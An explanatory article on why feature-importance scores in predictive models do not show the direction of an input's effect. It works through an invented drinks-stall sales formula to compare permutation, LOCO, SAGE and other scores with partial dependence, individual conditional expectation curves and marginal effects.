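# Feature importance and feature effects: why variable-selection weights do not show which way an input pushes a prediction

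## Three questions to ask about an input to a model

Feature importance and feature effects explain different things about a predictive model. An importance score measures how much the model, or its accuracy, depends on an input. An effect is the change in the prediction when the input's value changes, including the sign, size and shape of that change. The two are easy to confuse because a long bar in an importance chart seems to show what drives the outcome. This confusion has practical consequences in forecasting. For example, the Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network that predicts several steps ahead, assigns non-negative "selection weights" to its inputs, and a reader can easily mistake a large weight on price for evidence of what a price rise would do.

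A trained model can be treated here as a function $f$ that takes a list of values, such as today's price and temperature, and returns a prediction. Each input variable is called a feature, which forecasters also call a covariate. The function stays the same after training, and anyone with access to it can enter new values and see how the prediction changes.

There are three separate questions to ask about a feature: how much it matters to the prediction, whether a higher value pushes the prediction up or down, and what shape its effect has. The prediction may follow the feature along a straight line, jump at a threshold, level off, or fall and then rise again. Someone who knows the shape can work out the other two answers. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) mentions importance measures that are calculated this way, as the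 standard deviation of a feature's effect curve, but the curve cannot be recovered from its standard deviation.

All of this concerns the model directly and the world only indirectly. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) list what people may mean when they call a feature relevant: it correlates with the outcome, it adds information that the other features lack, it improves accuracy, it changes the output of the fitted function, or it causes the outcome. These senses can agree in simple settings but differ when features depend on one another or the model is wrong. For example, a model may predict lower sales as price rises even if the higher price does not cause the lower sales.

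Explanations can also be global, describing how the model behaves on average over a dataset, or local, accounting for a single prediction. A retailer setting next year's price policy would want a global explanation, while a store manager puzzled by Tuesday's forecast would want a local one. The questions of amount, direction and shape apply to both kinds, and the answers for one Tuesday can differ from those for the year.

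### A drinks stall with three inputs

An invented example keeps the questions apart. A stall sells hot chocolate and lemonade, and a model predicts its daily sales as

$$\text{sales} = 100 - 10p + 10m + \frac{(T-18)^2}{5}$$

Here $p$ is the price (−1 for low, +1 for high), $m$ is promotion (−1 for none, +1 for an active campaign) and $T$ is the temperature in degrees Celsius. The three features vary independently.

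| Feature | Values and their chances | Term in the formula | Range of the term | Standard deviation of the term | Prediction as the feature rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | −1 or +1, each 1/2 | −10p | 20 | 10 | falls |
| Promotion | −1 or +1, each 1/2 | +10m | 20 | 10 | rises |
| Temperature | 8, 18 or 28, with chances 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | (T−18)²/5 | 20 | 10 | falls, then rises |

The temperature term equals 20 on cold and hot days and 0 on mild ones. Cold and hot days together make up half of all days, so this term, like the other two, takes one of two values 20 apart with equal chance. Any score that depends only on how far a feature moves the prediction must therefore be equal for all three features. Raskutti and colleagues' definition of an irrelevant feature provides one such score, the largest change in the output that altering the feature alone can produce. A feature is irrelevant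 if this score is zero. For the stall, the score is 20 for every feature. The definition uses the absolute value of the change, which removes the sign, so an owner who has only these scores cannot tell whether to raise the price or cut it.

Temperature also shows that a local answer can differ from a global one. On a day at 8 degrees, warming to 18 lowers predicted sales by 20. On a day at 18 degrees, warming to 28 or cooling to 8 raises them by 20. If the formula also holds between the listed temperatures, its slope is −4 sales per degree at 8, zero at 18 and +4 at 28. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish irrelevance at a point, where the slope is zero, from irrelevance in a neighbourhood, where small changes in the feature do not change the output, and from irrelevance everywhere. For smooth functions, irrelevance everywhere implies the other two, but a zero slope at one point implies neither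 of the others. At 18 degrees, temperature is irrelevant only in the first and weakest sense, and over the year it matters as much as price.

The stall's formula is additive, meaning that each feature's term does not depend on the other features. Many models are not additive. Ewald and colleagues use a small example in which the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is 1, and 0 otherwise. Changing the first feature from 0 to 1 raises a correct prediction from 0 to 1 if the second feature is 0, but lowers it from 1 to 0 if the second is 1. When one feature's effect depends on another feature's value, this is called an interaction. Here, the direction of the first feature's effect depends entirely on the second, even though the prediction is worthless without the first.

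### Why linear regression makes the questions look like one

People who learned statistics through linear regression have some reason to treat importance and effect as the same thing. A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. According to *Variable importance in regression models* (Grömping, 2015), a raw coefficient reflects how a one-unit change in the feature influences the response when the other features are fixed. The coefficient's sign gives the direction of the effect, and the effect's shape is a straight line because the model is linear. The coefficient also comes close to giving the amount.

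A raw coefficient doesn't show how much a feature matters, because its size depends on the feature's units. The coefficient of a person's height grows a hundredfold when the analyst switches from centimetres to metres, while the predictions stay the same. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a tutorial for the Python library scikit-learn, fits a linear model of the logarithm of hourly wages to survey data from 1985. The largest raw coefficient, −0.117, is for not being a union member, compared with 0.055 for a year of education and −0.031 for a year of age. But union membership can change only from 0 to 1, whereas ages in the data run from 18 to 64. Multiplying each coefficient by the standard deviation of its feature puts them all on one scale, and age, experience and education then have the largest coefficients. The multiplication doesn't change the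 sign, so each scaled coefficient gives both the direction and the amount of a feature's effect.

The same tutorial shows how a coefficient's direction can be misread. Older workers in the sample earn more, yet the coefficient on age is negative because it describes how the prediction changes with age when experience and everything else stay fixed. Age and experience rise together in the data, so the model has little information to separate them. When the tutorial refits the model on different portions of the data, experience has a positive coefficient and age a negative one in some fits, and the signs are reversed in others. Grömping also objects to using rescaled coefficients to measure importance when features are correlated. The stall's features are independent, so this problem does not arise in that example.

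In linear regression, statisticians have long meant several things by importance. Grömping describes three kinds that the political scientist Christopher Achen distinguished: theoretical importance (the raw coefficient, if the feature has a natural scale), level importance (the coefficient times the feature's mean) and dispersion importance (the coefficient rescaled by the standard deviations of feature and response). For the stall's price these are −10, 0 and about −0.58. Level importance is zero only because the two prices are coded −1 and +1, which average out. All three measures can keep a sign, but dividing up the explained variance instead removes it. Grömping's earlier article, *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (2007), explains that when features are uncorrelated, each one's share is its squared coefficient times its variance.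 Price and promotion, with coefficients of −10 and +10, therefore each get 100.

Temperature breaks the arrangement altogether. Suppose an analyst fits a linear regression to the stall's predictions, using price, promotion and temperature as they stand. The result is

$$110 - 10p + 10m + 0 \cdot T$$

The best straight line through a symmetric U is flat, because the rise on the hot side cancels the fall on the cold side. This regression accounts for 200 of the 300 units of variance in the predictions. The other 100 come from temperature, but the table of coefficients doesn't show them.

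*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version. It uses a function that adds a squared term in one feature to a linear term in another. The two features are independent, and the squared one is distributed symmetrically around zero. The paper measures a feature's importance by the average absolute value of its SHAP values, which are its signed contributions to individual predictions. If the squared term is made large enough, its feature becomes the more important of the two, but that feature's coefficient in the best linear summary remains exactly zero.

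It is harder to say how often this happens in practice. In a simulation with 100 repetitions, Kim and colleagues found that about 56% of the features ranked highest by importance had no clear linear direction, but they had deliberately planted symmetric, interacting and redundant features in the data, so the figure does not estimate a typical rate. Their results on seven public datasets are more useful here. They trained random forests, which are averages of many decision trees, and fitted a linear summary to each forest's predictions. For airfoil noise and power-plant output, every top-ranked feature had a clear sign. For bike rentals, 36% of the top-ranked features did not, because the confidence intervals of their coefficients included zero. The linear summary also reproduced only about 40% of the variation in the bike model's predictions, so even the clear signs there describe a modest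 part of what the model does. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the ranking alone whether a dataset's important features have a clear direction.

### Two published ways of drawing the line

*Interpretable Machine Learning*, a survey by Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), divides global explanations into feature importance and feature effect. Importance ranks features by how relevant they were for the prediction. An effect describes how a change in a feature changes the predicted outcome, and analysts usually draw it as a curve. Ewald and colleagues use the same terms but tie importance more narrowly to predictive performance. They count a feature as important if the model predicts worse without its information.

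A different pair comes from Främling (2023), in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, who starts from decision theory. There, importance is how much changing a feature's value can change the outcome, compared with other features, and accuracy plays no part. Influence is a signed amount for one case, measured from a reference level. In a linear model with weight $w_i$ the importance of feature $i$ is $w_i$, and its influence on the prediction for a case with value $x_i$ is

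$$w_i x_i - w_i E(X_i)$$

where $E(X_i)$ is the feature's average. Främling illustrates this with a student's grade average. The credits for each course are its importance. No influence exists anywhere in the calculation until someone brings in a comparison, such as the average grades of the other students. A student who earns exactly the average grade in the course with the most credits then gets an influence of zero for it, although no other course can move the overall result as far.

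Främling tested this on a linear function with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, at a point where every feature was at its average. The importances matched the four weights. The influences should all be zero at that point, and the estimates from two widely used methods scattered around zero, with signs that changed at random between runs. Främling picked average cases because they show the contrast most clearly. For a case far from the average, the influences would be large and their signs steady, but it would still be true that a feature can have a local score near zero and be important across the dataset, as *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) also notes.

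The two vocabularies do not match term for term. Molnar and colleagues read the weights in a linear model as effects, while Främling calls the same weights importances. The difference is hard to notice in decision theory, where weights are positive by convention and so do not indicate direction. Influence also differs from effect. On a day at 18 degrees, the stall's temperature term is 0, against an average of 10, so the influence of temperature on that day's prediction is −10. Yet both a warmer and a colder day would raise predicted sales by 20, so reading the −10 as "temperature lowers sales" would misdescribe the formula.

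Other authors use these terms differently. *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* (2020) uses "importance" only for usefulness in prediction and "impact" for the effect on the response. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) classifies partial dependence plots as a method that determines importance by the sensitivity of the output, though most authors treat them as the standard picture of an effect. *Methods Overview*, a chapter in Molnar's textbook, notes that in linear regression people also use "effect" for the product of a coefficient and a feature's value.

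From here on, an *importance score* is a number for how much a model, or its accuracy, depends on a feature. It does not show the direction of that dependence. An *effect*, as Molnar and colleagues use the term, is how the prediction changes when the feature's value changes. An *effect curve* plots the prediction, or its change, against the values of one feature. A *contribution*, which Främling calls influence, is the signed amount credited to a feature for moving one prediction away from a *baseline*, the reference prediction or input that the analyst measures from.

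## What importance scores measure

Most importance scores are based on how much worse a model's predictions become when the analyst withholds a feature's information. The scores differ in how the analyst withholds it, and we can calculate each one by hand for the drinks stall. Suppose actual sales follow the stall's formula exactly, so the model $f$ initially makes no errors. Let $Y$ be the outcome, $X_j$ the feature of interest, $X_{-j}$ all the other features, and $L$ the loss, or penalty for a wrong prediction. The loss is squared error unless stated otherwise.

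### Six scores for the stall

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests. The analyst shuffles one column of the data, so that each day keeps its own promotion and temperature but receives some other day's price. Writing $\tilde X_j$ for the shuffled feature, Ewald and colleagues define the score as

$$\text{PFI}_j = E\left[L(Y, f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\right] - E\left[L(Y, f(X))\right]$$

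About half of the stall's days keep the same price after shuffling. On the other half, the prediction moves by 20, which gives a squared error of 400, so the mean squared error is 200. Shuffling promotion or temperature gives the same result, because their terms vary by the same amount. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the error after shuffling by the error before it instead of taking the difference, so a feature the model does not rely on scores 1. If random noise with a variance of 100 affected the stall's sales, the ratio would be 300/100, or 3, for every feature.

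Shuffling tests a fixed model. The analyst can instead delete the column, train a new model $f^{(-j)}$ on the rest and compare the two. This is leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO):

$$\text{LOCO}_j = E\left[L(Y, f^{(-j)}(X_{-j}))\right] - E\left[L(Y, f(X))\right]$$

Without the price column, a new model can do no better than assume the average price. Its squared error is then the variance of the price term, which is 100, and the other two features also score 100. Permutation importance is twice as large because the wrong prices in a shuffled column add variance of their own. *Grouped variable importance with random forests* (2014) shows that a feature's permutation importance in an additive model is twice the variance of its term. Fisher and colleagues point out that LOCO involves two models, so it does not measure how much either one relies on the feature.

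Conditional importance has the same formula as permutation importance, but the replacement value comes from the distribution of $X_j$ given the other features. Fisher and colleagues give the example of predicting a promotion at work from age and wealth. Shuffling wealth only among people of the same age isolates what wealth adds to the prediction beyond age. Exact matches are rare in most datasets, so they also suggest predicting wealth from age and shuffling only the prediction errors. At the stall, promotion and temperature carry no information about price, so the conditional importance of price is again 200.

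Variance shares leave the outcome out altogether. The first-order Sobol index is the part of the variance in the predictions that a feature accounts for on its own:

$$S_j = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\left(E[f(X) \mid X_j]\right)}{\operatorname{Var}(f(X))}$$

Each of the stall's features has a variance share of 100/300, or one third. The formula uses only predictions, so a variance share cannot show whether a feature makes the model more accurate.

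Tree models have a score of their own. A regression tree repeatedly splits the data in two at a threshold, and each split reduces the variance of the outcome within the resulting groups. Split gain, or mean decrease in impurity, adds up these reductions over all splits on a feature:

$$\text{Gain}_j = \sum_{s \text{ on } X_j} \left(w_s V_s - w_{s,\text{left}} V_{s,\text{left}} - w_{s,\text{right}} V_{s,\text{right}}\right)$$

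Here $w$ is the share of the data in a group and $V$ is the variance of the outcome in that group. For a forest, the analyst averages the scores over the trees. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) lists one version, Gini importance, among the measures in the original random forest algorithm. In a tree that keeps splitting until every group is uniform, each of the stall's features has a score of 100.

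Loss-based Shapley importance borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced the best-known version, SAGE, in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020). Let $f_S$ be the model's average prediction given only the features in a set $S$. The payoff of $S$ is the error that those features remove, and a feature's score is the average amount it adds to the payoff when the features join in random order:

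$$v(S) = E\left[L(Y, f_\varnothing)\right] - E\left[L(Y, f_S(X_S))\right], \qquad \phi_j = E_\pi\left[v(B_j \cup \{j\}) - v(B_j)\right]$$

$B_j$ is the set of features that come before $j$ in the random order $\pi$. Each of the stall's features reduces the error by 100 units wherever it comes in the order, so each scores 100.

| Score | Question it answers | Price | Promotion | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
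| Permutation | How much does this model's accuracy depend on the column? | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Removal and refitting (LOCO) | How much accuracy would a new model lose without it? | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conditional | How much does this model gain from what only this feature carries? | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Variance share | How much of the spread in predictions comes from it alone? | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
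| Split gain, full tree | How much variance did the tree remove by splitting on it? | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SAGE | What is its average share of the model's accuracy? | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Every row is a tie, although one feature lowers sales, one raises them and one does both.

Two of the ties depend on a flexible model. If the analyst uses linear regression for LOCO, temperature scores 0 because the fitted line makes no use of it. Split gain depends on the tree's depth. A tree-building algorithm chooses the split with the largest immediate gain. That gain is 100 for price or promotion but 33 for temperature, because a single threshold can separate cold days from the rest but cannot also separate mild days from hot ones. A tree two levels deep therefore splits only on price and promotion, and temperature scores 0. The U shape does affect the score here, but the analyst cannot tell the resulting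 low score from one caused by a weak effect.

### Where the sign disappears

Permutation importance loses the sign by squaring the effect. Fisher and colleagues derive this step for a feature coded 0 or 1 and a model that predicts the true average outcome. In the difference form, their result is

$$\text{PFI}_j = \operatorname{Var}(X_j)\sum_{t \in \{0,1\}} \left\{ \left(\text{average effect}\right)_t^2 + \left(\text{variance of the effect}\right)_t \right\}$$

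where the subscript $t$ refers to the cases with $X_j = t$. They state it for causal effects, assuming that the other features account for everything that influences both $X_j$ and the outcome. Recoded as 0 and 1, the stall's price has a variance of 1/4 and an effect of −20 on every day, so its importance is 1/4 × (400 + 400) = 200. An effect of +20 gives the same number. The variance term has a consequence of its own: a treatment that helps half of the patients and harms the other half equally has an average effect of zero but still receives a positive importance.

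Variance shares and split gain lose the sign of an input's effect because they are computed from variances. Other scores, such as the mean absolute SHAP value, lose it by taking absolute values. LOCO and SAGE compare errors, and squared error is the same whether a forecast is 20 too high or 20 too low.

Permutation importance would still not show direction if the loss penalized overshoots more than shortfalls. Suppose the stall's owner minds unsold lemonade more than disappointed customers, and so counts the squared error of an overshoot twice. Shuffling prices replaces high with low as often as low with high, so it produces equal numbers of overshoots and shortfalls whether higher prices raise or lower sales. Permutation importance rises from 200 to 300 for all three features.

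### Importance scores that carry a sign

Some importance scores can be negative, and it is tempting to read a minus sign as "lowers the prediction". Fisher and colleagues' formula for linear models shows why this is wrong. With independent features and squared error, the difference form of permutation importance is

$$\text{PFI}_j = 2 \operatorname{Cov}(Y, X_j)\, \beta_j$$

The covariance gives the feature's direction in the data, and the coefficient $\beta_j$ gives its direction in the model. Both are −10 for price and +10 for promotion, so the product is positive for both features. If a faulty model had a coefficient of +10 for price while customers still bought less at high prices, the score would be −200. It would also be −200 if the model had a coefficient of −10 for promotion while promotion still raised sales. A negative score here means that the feature's direction in the model is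 opposite to its direction in the data, so the model would predict better with the column scrambled.

In forecasting, the same misreading can occur separately for every past value and every future step. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, calculate loss-based Shapley values for individual input cells, where a cell is one feature at one lag, such as humidity five hours ago. They mask a cell by replacing it with the feature's average in the training data. The payoff of a set $S$ of unmasked cells is the negative squared error of the forecast at horizon $h$:

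$$v_h(S) = -\left(Y_h - \hat Y_h|_S\right)^2$$

This gives a separate score for each combination of feature, lag and horizon. A positive score means that keeping the feature at that lag reduced the error at that horizon, not that the feature raised the forecast.

The stall can illustrate this if its three inputs serve as the cells. Unmasking one of them shifts the forecast by a fixed amount $q$, whatever else is masked. It then follows from Zhao and colleagues' expansion of the squared error that the cell's score is

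$$\phi = q\,(e_\varnothing + e_{\text{full}})$$

Here $e_\varnothing$ is the error (actual minus forecast) when every input is masked, and $e_{\text{full}}$ is the error when none are masked. The stall's model is perfect, so $e_{\text{full}}$ is zero. With every input at its average, the forecast is 100.

| Day | Actual sales | Shift in forecast due to price | Score of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, high price, no promotion | 80 | −10 | +200 |
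| Mild, low price, promotion | 120 | +10 | +200 |
| Cold, high price, promotion | 120 | −10 | −200 |

Price has the same positive score on both mild days, although it lowers one forecast and raises the other. On the cold day, the high price also lowers the forecast by 10, but its score is negative because sales were above average for other reasons.

The sign is still useful for its purpose, separating cells that helped the forecast from cells that hurt it. Zhao and colleagues deleted cells in order of importance and measured how quickly accuracy fell, in 27 runs covering three datasets, three kinds of model and three training seeds. Ranking by signed score beat PAX-TS, a simpler perturbation method, in 24 runs, while ranking by absolute score beat it in only 14. The advantage did not hold when they filled the deleted cells with values inferred from the remaining ones.

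The paper averages absolute scores to describe when a feature matters and at which horizons, which removes even this sign. The timing results were good in a synthetic test, where the truth is known. In a 24-step input window, one feature carried information only at positions 8 to 11 and another only at positions 16 to 19. The estimated centres were 9.7 and 17.0, against true values of 9.5 and 17.5. On real weather data, the top feature was potential temperature for a recurrent network and a small transformer, but air density for a linear forecaster. Zhao and colleagues did not test the Temporal Fusion Transformer and list doing so as future work.

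### Correlated features share importance or hide it

The stall's scores agree because its features are independent. Suppose its records contained two identical price columns. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) describes how two common forms of penalised linear regression treat identical features. Lasso gives one of them the whole coefficient, and ridge regression divides it equally. Ignoring the shrinkage that both penalties cause, the stall's price coefficients would be −10 and 0 with lasso, and −5 and −5 with ridge. The two models would make the same prediction on every real day, but their importance scores would differ.

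| Score of the two price columns | Coefficients −10 and 0 | Coefficients −5 and −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 200 and 0 | 50 and 50 |
| Conditional | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Removal and refitting | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| SAGE, conditional version | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |

Halving a coefficient cuts permutation importance to a quarter, so even the total for the pair falls from 200 to 100. Conditional importance and LOCO are zero for both columns because either can replace the other. An analyst who deleted every feature with a LOCO score of zero would delete both and lose price entirely.

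The conditional version of SAGE fills in missing features with values consistent with the features the model still has, so it splits the credit equally. The second column gets 50 even from a model that never uses it. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) also points out this property for Shapley-based scores. The marginal version ignores the link between the columns when it fills in the missing one, and gives 100 and 0 for the first model.

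Near-copies behave similarly. Zhao and colleagues built a forecasting task in which two equally noisy copies of one signal drove the outcome. At a correlation of 0.98, masking one input cell at a time assigned the pair about 50% of its joint value, while their Shapley estimate assigned it 104%. At a correlation of 0.20, the results were 84% and 72%, a difference that could not be distinguished from the variation between runs. Raskutti and colleagues show that how split gain is divided between identical features can depend on how the algorithm breaks ties.

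Permuting correlated features also creates combinations of values that never occur in real data. Ewald and colleagues give a minimal example in which the outcome is pure noise with variance 1, the second feature is an exact copy of the first, and the model predicts $x_1 - x_2$. On real data this prediction is always zero, which is the best possible. Shuffling $x_1$ makes the two features differ and raises the error from 1 to 3, so a feature unrelated to the outcome gets an importance of 2. In their simulation, a fitted linear model contained a similar term, $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, for two nearly identical features with no connection to the outcome.

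Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. König, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Feature Importance*, argue that testing a model outside the usual data gives more insight into its mechanism, which is desirable when safety is the concern. They also generalise the two scores by letting the analyst choose a set of features $G$ and replacing $X_j$ with values that preserve its relationship with $G$ only. An empty $G$ gives permutation importance, and a $G$ containing all the other features gives conditional importance.

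### What a score of zero means

Much of the disagreement between methods comes from different definitions of irrelevance. Raskutti and colleagues call each definition a *null importance*, and they distinguish the one a method is meant to detect from the one a zero score actually establishes. In one of their examples, $X_1$ influences $X_2$, which influences $X_3$, which influences the outcome. A model that has $X_3$ gains nothing from $X_1$, so LOCO gives $X_1$ a score of zero. Its loss-based Shapley value is positive because $X_1$ helps in combinations of inputs that lack $X_3$. Both scores are correct, but an analyst who wants to know whether $X_1$ can be dropped needs the LOCO score.

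Importance scores also depend on the loss function. Ewald and colleagues construct a feature that changes how widely the outcome varies but not its average. The best model under squared error doesn't use this feature, so its permutation and conditional importance are zero even though it is related to the outcome. For an optimal model under cross-entropy, a loss that evaluates the whole predicted distribution, a conditional importance of zero does establish that the feature adds no information. Ewald and colleagues stress that no single score can reveal more than one type of association. For example, their permutation and LOCO rankings for the same random forest of bike rentals differ without contradicting each other, because information a feature shares with others can raise its permutation importance.

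Raskutti and colleagues ran simulations with ten known data-generating mechanisms. For nearly all the methods, they made predictions with the true function instead of a fitted model, so poor model fit can't explain these differences. When two features were redundant, permutation importance was high for both, while LOCO scores for all the relevant features were so low that estimation error hid the signal. In chains like the one above, SAGE assigned more importance to the intermediate features than any other method did.

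Harel and colleagues ask whether one score could satisfy everyone, and prove two results against it. They start from a value function, which assigns a value to every set of features, and compare rules for turning those values into scores. If the value is the variance that a set explains, the stall's duplicated price column scores 100 by its value alone, 0 by the loss from removing it, 50 by the Shapley average and 100 by its largest gain in any combination. They then add requirements that seem hard to refuse:

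- A global score should be the average of the local scores. This contradicts the axioms behind the largest-gain rule, because a feature's best combination can differ from case to case, and the maximum of an average is not the average of the maxima.
- If a model predicts the data perfectly, its scores should match the scores for the data themselves. Together with the properties of SHAP, this holds only if every set of features has a value of zero in the data.

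The local-global conflict does not affect Shapley averages, because they are linear in the value function. The data-model conflict does affect them. It arises when columns duplicate each other, such as height in centimetres and height in inches, and a model may use one and ignore the other. One could drop the requirement that perfect models have the same scores. The conditional version of SAGE keeps the scores equal in the stall example, but only by crediting a column that the model ignores. The theorems rule out reading a model's score as a property of the world without further assumptions, but I don't think they show that importance scores are useless.

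### What the scores are good for

Many practical decisions do not depend on the direction of a feature's effect. An owner deciding whether to keep paying for a weather feed needs to know how much accuracy the forecasts would lose without it, and LOCO measures that loss even if the effect of temperature is U-shaped. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor who wants to know whether measuring a certain biomarker is necessary for the best possible prediction. Fisher and colleagues note that importance scores can identify the features that need precise measurement and the situations in which a model may fail.

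Importance scores can also help with debugging. If the stall's dataset included the number of cups washed at closing time, which nobody knows when the forecast is due, a very high importance for that column would expose the mistake. Knowing whether the column raised or lowered the forecast would not help diagnose it.

The right score for feature selection depends on what the analyst will do next. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions against selecting features by global Shapley score by default, citing counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen. When features are redundant, the analyst can score them as a group. Shuffling the stall's two price columns together gives a score of 200 for either model, and refitting without both gives 100. These joint scores show the importance that the separate scores hid or divided.

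A feature's importance score in one model may also differ widely from its score in other models that predict equally well. Fisher and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all models of a given class whose error is close to that of a reference model. If even the highest value is low, the analyst can drop the feature with little loss of accuracy. If the lowest value is high, every good model in the class relies heavily on it. They applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary system for predicting reoffending, by studying models that reproduce its scores. They found that race, sex and their potential proxies were probably not the dominant factors in those scores.

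The choice of data affects all of these uses. Ewald and colleagues recommend calculating importance on data that was not used to train the model, because if the model is overfitted, pure noise can look important on the training data.

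## What effect curves measure

The drinks stall's three features tie on every importance score, but effect curves distinguish them because the curves plot predictions instead of errors or variances. Methods for drawing these curves differ mainly in how they treat the other features while the feature of interest changes.

### Partial dependence and individual curves

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, introduced the most common effect curve, partial dependence. To find its height at the high price, the analyst enters the high price for every day in the data, leaves each day's promotion and temperature alone, and averages the predictions. The low price gets the same treatment. If $v$ is the value entered for feature $j$ and $x_{-j}^{(i)}$ holds the other features of case $i$, the definition and its estimate from $n$ cases are

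$$\text{PD}_j(v) = E\left[f(v, X_{-j})\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\left(v, x_{-j}^{(i)}\right)$$

Over all the stall's days, the promotion term averages 0 and the temperature term averages 10. The curve for price therefore starts at 100 + 10 + 0 + 10 = 120 and ends at 100 − 10 + 0 + 10 = 100.

| Feature | Values entered | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Price | low, high | 120, 100 |
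| Promotion | none, active | 100, 120 |
| Temperature | 8, 18, 28 degrees | 120, 100, 120 |

The highest and lowest points on each curve differ by 20 sales, which matches the inputs' equal importance. But the owner can now also see that a higher price lowers the prediction and that predicted sales are lowest on mild days.

Averaging the model's predictions over only the days that actually had a given price may seem simpler, but it can hide the effect of price. Suppose the owner ran promotions on all high-price days and no others. The average prediction would then be 110 at either price, because the promotion would offset the price rise, but partial dependence would still fall from 120 to 100. Friedman shows that if a model is the sum of a term for one feature and a term for all the others, partial dependence recovers the feature's term up to a constant, whatever the correlations in the data.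 If the model is a product of two such terms, partial dependence recovers the feature's term up to a constant factor, whereas averages over actual cases have neither property.

Friedman recommended partial dependence as a summary only where the feature's effect does not depend too strongly on the other features. As a check, he suggested drawing the curve separately for a few randomly chosen cases. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, developed this check into a method of its own, the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. It shows what the model would predict for one case as one feature changes:

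$$\text{ICE}_j^{(i)}(v) = f\left(v, x_{-j}^{(i)}\right)$$

The partial dependence curve is the average of the individual curves. For the stall's price, the individual curve falls from 100 to 80 on mild days without a promotion, from 140 to 120 on cold or hot days with a promotion, and from 120 to 100 on all other days. These lines are parallel, as they are in any additive model. Goldstein and colleagues shift the curves to start at zero, which makes differences in slope easier to see. The stall's price lines would then coincide. Curves that spread apart after the shift indicate an interaction.

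### Slopes, steps and the temperature curve

Statisticians often report a single number, the marginal effect, in place of a curve. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, describe two versions. The more popular one is the derivative, or slope, of the prediction with respect to the feature. The other is the forward difference, the actual change in the prediction after a step of size $h$:

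$$\text{fME}_j = f(x_j + h, x_{-j}) - f(x_j, x_{-j})$$

A forward difference is the vertical distance between two points on a case's individual curve. The two versions agree for a straight line but not for the stall's temperature curve, if its formula holds at all temperatures.

| Day | Slope per degree | Change that the slope implies for +10 degrees | Actual change for +10 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
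| 8 degrees | −4 | −40 | −20 |
| 18 degrees | 0 | 0 | +20 |
| 28 degrees | +4 | +40 | +60 |

Analysts usually average marginal effects over the data. With cold, mild and hot days in proportions of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the average slope of temperature is zero. An analyst who reported only this average would miss an effect as large as that of price. The slope at the average temperature, 18 degrees, is also zero, because that is the bottom of the U. Scholbeck and colleagues warn that opposite effects can cancel in this way, and they argue against summarising a non-linear model by its average marginal effect.

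Forward differences also have problems. The average change is +20 sales for a step of +10 degrees, and also for a step of −10 degrees. Most of the first average comes from hot days, where the step leads to 38 degrees, and most of the second comes from cold days, where it leads to −2. The stall has no data at either temperature. Scholbeck and colleagues advise caution with steps that leave the range of the training data and suggest shortening them where possible.

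An exact change can also miss what happens along the way. Predicted sales are the same at 8 and 28 degrees but dip by 20 in between. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore add a non-linearity measure, which compares the predictions along the path with a straight line between its end points and equals 1 if the path is straight. For the stall, it is about 0.63 from 8 to 18 degrees and −5 from 8 to 28 degrees. A negative value means the straight line fits the predictions worse than a constant equal to their average.

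For decision trees and forests, Scholbeck and colleagues recommend forward differences over slopes. A tree's prediction is constant between thresholds, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, even for a feature with a large effect. A forward difference measures the change in prediction if its step is large enough to cross a threshold.

### Interactions that flatten the average curve

The temperature effect cancels only when someone averages slopes, and its partial dependence curve still has the right shape. An interaction can flatten the curve itself. Take a model with two independent features, $a$ and $b$, each −1 or +1 with equal chance:

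$$f = 10ab$$

Setting $a = +1$ for every case gives a prediction of +10 for half of the cases and −10 for the other half, so the average is 0. Setting $a = -1$ also gives an average of 0, so the partial dependence curve of $a$ is flat. But if the outcome follows the model exactly, the permutation importance of $a$ is 200, because shuffling $a$ moves half of the predictions by 20, as shuffling the stall's price does.

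The individual curves explain the discrepancy. They rise from −10 to +10 where $b$ is +1 and fall from +10 to −10 where $b$ is −1, so no single direction is correct for $a$. A flat line does not describe any of the cases.

Goldstein and colleagues obtained the same result with a fitted model. They simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome fell as a feature $X_2$ increased if a third feature was negative, and rose equally steeply otherwise. They then trained boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees, on the data. The partial dependence curve for $X_2$ was nearly flat, but the individual curves formed two groups of nearly straight lines, one rising and one falling.

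Their random forest for Boston home values is a less artificial example. The partial dependence curve for home age was largely flat, with perhaps a slight decline, but the individual curves diverged by up to about 14% of the range of home values. Age made almost no difference to any prediction below about 60 on the dataset's scale. Above that, predictions rose with age in some districts and fell in others. Colouring the curves by the average number of rooms suggested that the direction depended on home size, with older housing going with higher predicted values in districts with larger homes and lower ones in districts with smaller homes.

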